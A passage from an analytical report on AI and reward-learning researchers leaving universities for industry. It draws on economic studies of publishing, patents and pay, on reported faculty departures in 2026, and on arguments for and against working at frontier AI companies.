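Finn co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds AI models for robots, and Ermon co-founded Inception, which builds language models. Finn was still co-advising four of Sadigh's doctoral students in August 2026.

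Stanford also still teaches DPO, though its three student authors are no longer on campus. Slides for the 2026 version of CS224R (Stanford, 2026) cover DPO and RLHF together, and then how the leading companies train their models.

### Publication and people as routes into industry

DPO spread without its authors having to move to companies. Zephyr and Tülu 2, which used it, came out in autumn 2023, about a year before any of the student authors is known to have been at a company. Other developers needed only the paper, public data and modest computing power. The method also solved a problem they already had, and they could quickly check whether it worked using standard tests.

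*Inverse Reward Design* was also published openly, but Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan does not cite it, even though Dragan and Rohin Shah had both worked on the idea. Hiring people who know an idea well doesn't guarantee that the company will use it. Inverse reward design requires a developer to track many possible reward functions and plan cautiously among them, which is much harder to add to an existing system than a new loss.

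People matter more for the practical knowledge that a paper leaves out. Geng and Lambert describe two versions of a model, the first of which was worse at the imitation stage but much better after DPO. A team that judged each stage separately would have thrown away the better starting point. Researchers learn this by working on a full training system, which most university groups don't have. Ai2 publishes its data and methods, so outsiders can learn from its mistakes, but the largest companies rarely do the same.

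For universities, the bigger loss may be the students' later ideas. Rafailov and his co-authors published a derivation, a loss function and results that other researchers could check. His 2025 talk described a research direction but no method that others could reproduce. One talk is weak evidence of how much he will publish, but his employer has a commercial reason to keep the details private.

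## What studies of AI faculty departures show about students and published research

Economists have tracked tens of thousands of AI researchers and measured how much they published after leaving universities. These studies are large enough to show what usually happens, which a few dozen careers in reward learning cannot. But the studies cover every branch of AI, and their data end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

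### Papers and patents after a move

The Becker Friedman Institute's figure of 65% fewer papers a year comes from a March 2026 working paper by the economist Ufuk Akcigit and three colleagues. They linked a database of academic papers to US Census Bureau records of people's employers and earnings, which let them track 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who had stopped publishing.

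Researchers who leave universities may differ from those who stay, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Akcigit and colleagues instead compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. People in both groups were willing to change jobs. In outline, the calculation is

effect of leaving = (change in output for those who moved to industry) − (change in output for those who moved between universities)

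They applied this to moves made from 2004 to 2018, measuring changes in the number of papers and patents on a logarithmic scale. Three years after a move, the estimate for papers was −1.04, which means that researchers who left were publishing about 35% as many papers as they would have if their output had changed as the comparison group's did (exp(−1.04) ≈ 0.35). The estimate for patents was +1.84, or about 530% more than they would have had on the same basis.

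The large percentage increase in patents is a small absolute increase because these researchers averaged only 0.06 patents a year before moving, compared with 2.09 papers. Applied to those averages, the estimates imply about 0.4 patents and 0.7 papers a year after the move, so a typical mover gains a third of a patent a year and gives up more than one paper. The patent estimate is also much less precise. Based on its standard error, the plausible range is about 120% to 1,700% more patents, while the range for papers is 57% to 71% fewer.

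The drop in papers was gradual, at 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later and 59% the year after that, probably because papers already under way continued to appear. Some of Dragan's papers from 2025 may also have been under way before the move.

The study is good evidence, but not proof, that moving to industry reduces publishing. The two groups' output followed similar trends before the moves, although the researchers who stayed in universities had published more, at 3.39 papers a year. Some researchers may join a company because they have already decided to stop writing papers and build products, and the method can't fully separate that decision from the effect of the job.

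The estimate also applies only to lasting moves. The team included only people who had worked at a university for four years before the move and outside universities for four years after it, so a professor who took two years' leave and came back would not be in the sample.

In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left universities for industry, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. But the university researchers counted include many salaried doctoral students who have published, so many of the younger people who left were probably new graduates taking their first job. About 70% of all those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

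Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017 young researchers moved more often to large, established companies, but no more often to other firms. Established companies were those with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old. This excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015, so the trend does not cover moves to all of today's frontier developers.

### How a published paper leads to a company job

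Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied how companies find the people they hire, using data on 150,000 computer science researchers from 2005 to 2020. They compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their later careers is due to the acceptance.

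Publishing a paper raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. This effect was stronger for men. Women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track university post after publishing.

This comparison can't show how a move affects later publishing, because the conference's decision determined who published, not who moved. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that researchers who joined top companies published less afterwards, and estimated the total loss at about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year. This estimate is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose whether to move.

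Strong conference papers predicted moves to top companies better than they predicted moves to universities. All three students who published direct preference optimization later went to companies, which fits this result. They might have had company offers without the paper, but it made their ability easy for employers to see. University groups face an awkward trade-off because their students also need strong conference papers to become professors.

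Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cite a 2025 study based on a model of nearly seven million papers. It found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations. The two groups differ in both career length and citations, so the comparison does not show how much either matters alone.

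### What students lose

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, examines how AI professors' departures from 2004 to 2018 affected start-ups founded by students from the universities they left. Those students founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning.

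Gofman and Jin tested whether the result came from wider changes at the universities that lost professors, or in their cities, and concluded that it probably did not. Their preferred explanation is that students learned less about AI. The same could happen in reward learning, and it might affect doctoral students most, since they depend heavily on one or two advisers. But the study did not measure whether students learned to lead a research group, which is very different from founding a company.

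The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share taking jobs in academia fell from 41.6% to 20%. Most of this shift came before ChatGPT. The figures are from Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr).

At the 2022 rate of 20%, an average of two in ten graduates would enter academia, with about a 38% chance that at most one would. The single professor among the ten most recent Berkeley graduates in the field is therefore close to what the wider trend predicts. The 20% probably includes postdocs, some of whom will never become professors, which would make Berkeley's record even more ordinary.

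Companies also recruit students before they finish their degrees. Sternlicht (2025) reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that a star student at the University of Chicago had dropped out of a doctorate for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Doctoral stipends are about $40,000 a year. A Northwestern professor was trying to recruit a researcher whom Google had invited to meet its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive.

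Some professors now consider this risk when they admit students. Naomi Saphra, who was about to join Boston University, told The Information that she would weigh applicants' likelihood of staying in the programme as well as their qualifications. A professor who guesses wrong may turn away someone who would have stayed. The problem is greater in subjects that take years to learn, such as reward learning.

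Universities have plenty of applicants. The head of computer science at Chicago told Sternlicht that doctoral applications had risen by about 12% in the past few years. Johns Hopkins was setting up an AI institute with room for 750 doctoral students and more than 100 new professors, and had received hundreds of applications for the faculty jobs. Some departments can therefore replace the people they lose, though a new professor of machine learning may know little about human models.

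Students also lose courses. Some told The Atlantic, according to ifanr, that classes had stopped suddenly because the professor had taken leave to join an AI company. Sadigh's partial leave had a similar effect at Stanford.

### Departures in 2026

The Atlantic's rough count found at least 80 current or former professors working at four leading AI companies, according to ifanr. The total includes professors who still hold a university post as well as those who resigned, so it does not show how many left universities in 2026. Dragan would qualify as a current professor. ifanr describes recruitment from mathematics, physics and biology as well as computer science, so reward-learning researchers can only be a small part of the total.

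The Information reported that departures had accelerated in 2026. According to Zhang's summary, it gave examples instead of a total. It named Koyejo and Bo Li, who went to Meta; Maissam Barkeshli, who went to Anthropic; and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who joined Google DeepMind on academic leave. Of the four, only Koyejo is known for work on learning from human preferences.

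Other professors came from fields outside AI. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, named three economists who had recently joined Google or Anthropic while on leave from their universities. She also reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who was also on leave, had announced a job in OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Safety teams therefore no longer recruit only from fields that study AI.

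Professors who go on leave can end up resigning. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, went to Anthropic on leave and then decided to stay, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Of the nine professors named in these reports, five were on leave, Levinstein had given up his post, and the terms for the other three were unclear.

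Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, expects most colleagues who go to AI companies on leave to stay there. In his ideal system, professors would learn things in industry that universities can't teach them and bring that knowledge back to their students. But he told The Information that he would find it very hard to return to students with little equipment after using a company's research resources.

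The 70% who stayed in industry in Akcigit's study somewhat support his prediction. But that figure includes many young people who had no post to return to, so it may overstate how many professors on leave will stay. Koyejo returned to academia after an earlier leave at Google. The Census data also can't distinguish leave from resignation, because they record who pays a person, not whether a university is keeping a job open.

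Part-time arrangements could preserve more teaching. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, 9.9% also had another job between 2001 and 2016, compared with 11.5% from 2017 to 2021. The share of their earnings from second jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both measures are probably too low, because most consulting income does not appear in the data.

Professors disagree about whether joint appointments have since become rarer, perhaps because their departments differ. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told Sternlicht that they had become rarer because companies were offering millions of dollars for full-time work.

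### The case for working inside a company

Pay is the most obvious attraction of industry. In 2021 an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of pay earned $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, up from $595,000 and $301,000 in 2001. These figures are in 2015 dollars and exclude unexercised share options. Most researchers who move gain far less. Those who left for industry ended up earning 63% more on average than similar researchers who moved between universities.

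Offers to a few people have since gone much higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Sanders and Schneier. They argue that universities should not try to compete on pay. They think important science comes from teams, so universities should pay students and postdocs more, limit the pay of star researchers and defend the freedom to publish.

Researchers value the freedom to publish, but probably not enough to make up for lower university pay. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20% less if they let them publish. A researcher who gave up a 63% pay premium would take a 39% pay cut, and one at the 99th percentile who moved from industry to a university would lose 80%. Universities can still attract people who care unusually strongly about independence or teaching.

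Computing power is harder to replace than salary. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a ten-year, $457 million facility at the University of Texas at Austin as the largest academic computing commitment in US history, and compares its cost to a few weeks' spending by one large cloud company. The gap may be even wider, since Sanders and Schneier put expected AI spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 at $650 billion, or about $445 million per company per day. Much of this pays for data centres that serve customers, so researchers can use only part of it.

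The argument for safety researchers joining a company also rests on access, since they may need to study models before release, see how people use them and change how the company trains them. ifanr reported that when Dragan joined DeepMind, she made clear that she needed its data, computing power and budget for safety research. Carroll's use of ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI is the clearest example of the benefit of this access.

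This argument is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Even without access to the newest models, university researchers can discover how a training method goes wrong, as Hong and colleagues did with incorrect models of humans and Carroll did with manipulation. But they usually need a company's help to find out how often it goes wrong with real users, or to test a remedy at full scale.

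Companies can also pursue long projects, as Bell Labs did and as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. ifanr notes that AlphaFold's predictions of more than 200 million protein structures have saved biologists months or years of work. But ifanr also cites a Financial Times report that Google had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors over the previous year and that nearly a quarter of its full-time core authors had left the company. Google said that the science team's direction had not changed and that its work had expanded. A researcher who joins a company to pursue one research agenda has no guarantee that the company will keep funding it.

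### The case for staying outside

Stephen Casper worries that knowing companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and which policies they recommend, even if they have not joined one. Casper studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT and had become a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School by July 2026. He told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic".

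This kind of self-censorship is plausible but very hard to measure, because the evidence would be papers that nobody writes. At least one case in reward learning counts against it, as OpenAI hired Carroll and Marcus Williams after their study of manipulative chatbots. But they had criticised a training practice rather than a particular company, and proposing stricter regulation might carry a greater risk.

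In May 2026 Casper promised never to work for a big technology company. He said a friend who worked in Congress had told him that lawmakers preferred to hear from experts with industry ties. He would still accept AI companies' money through a third party, because government funding had become uncertain. Professors who stay at universities can therefore still depend on AI companies for funding.

There is more direct evidence of censorship inside companies, but it is still anecdotal. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers, all technology companies, would not let them publish. He did not name the companies. His account is more credible because he chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, so he has little reason to make AI companies look worse. Companies may be more open about technical work than about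 policy. OpenAI, for example, published both the successes and the large errors of Carroll's forecasting method.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) explain why they stayed at Stanford and the University of Texas. They worry that expertise is collecting in a few companies whose staff use models months ahead of those the public can see. If professors and students keep leaving, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. The same facts could also justify joining one of these companies, since someone who wants to understand the newest models has good reason to work where they are.

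In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who trained many of the people he was addressing, wrote that he had once played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He believes staff at AI companies face the same temptation. His experience is a useful warning, but if everyone who put safety first followed his advice and resigned, the people who cared least about it would be left in charge of the models.

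Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, argues that when top researchers move to companies that keep their models private, the West becomes less able to compete with China's open models. Open models matter for reward learning because university researchers often need a model they can retrain, as Carroll did for his manipulation study.

Public institutions can still build such models. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose code, data and development process are all open. Sanders and Schneier praise it as an alternative to corporate AI, though its developers did not design it to compete with the most advanced systems. The departure of reward-learning professors probably has little effect on the supply of open models, because few of these professors built large models. It is likely to do more harm to the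 research that people do with those models.

### Why reward learning is hard to test separately

Like other AI researchers who leave universities, reward-learning researchers will probably publish less after several years in industry, and most who settle there will probably stay. The 65% figure may be too high for those on safety teams, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish a good deal of safety research. The average also covers every kind of employer outside universities, including those in health care, where leavers over 45 tended to go and where the incentives to publish may be quite different.

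Nobody can work out how many of the 1,000 AI papers missing each year would have been about reward learning. Counting papers by the field's former professors would not give the number, because their names still appear on work that students and colleagues mostly did. No study compares doctoral students whose adviser took a company job with similar students whose adviser stayed at the university.

It is not possible to tell whether the field has lost professors unusually fast. Of ten researchers who were established before ChatGPT (Dragan, Russell, Abbeel, Sadigh, Finn, Ermon, Hadfield-Menell, Fisac, Knox and Stone), Dragan and Abbeel took major company jobs in the following four years, though neither is known to have resigned their professorship. At the 2021 departure rate for researchers aged 40 or over, a group of ten would lose an average of about 0.4 people in four years, and would lose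 two or more only 7% of the time. At the rate for all ages, which includes students, the average would be 1.3, and two or more would leave over a third of the time. Neither rate fits this group well, and both may have risen since 2021.

Newer Census data could show whether AI researchers who left universities after ChatGPT's release stopped publishing sooner or returned less often. The data would not help much with reward learning specifically, because the Census Bureau does not allow researchers to report statistics on groups so small that readers might identify their members.
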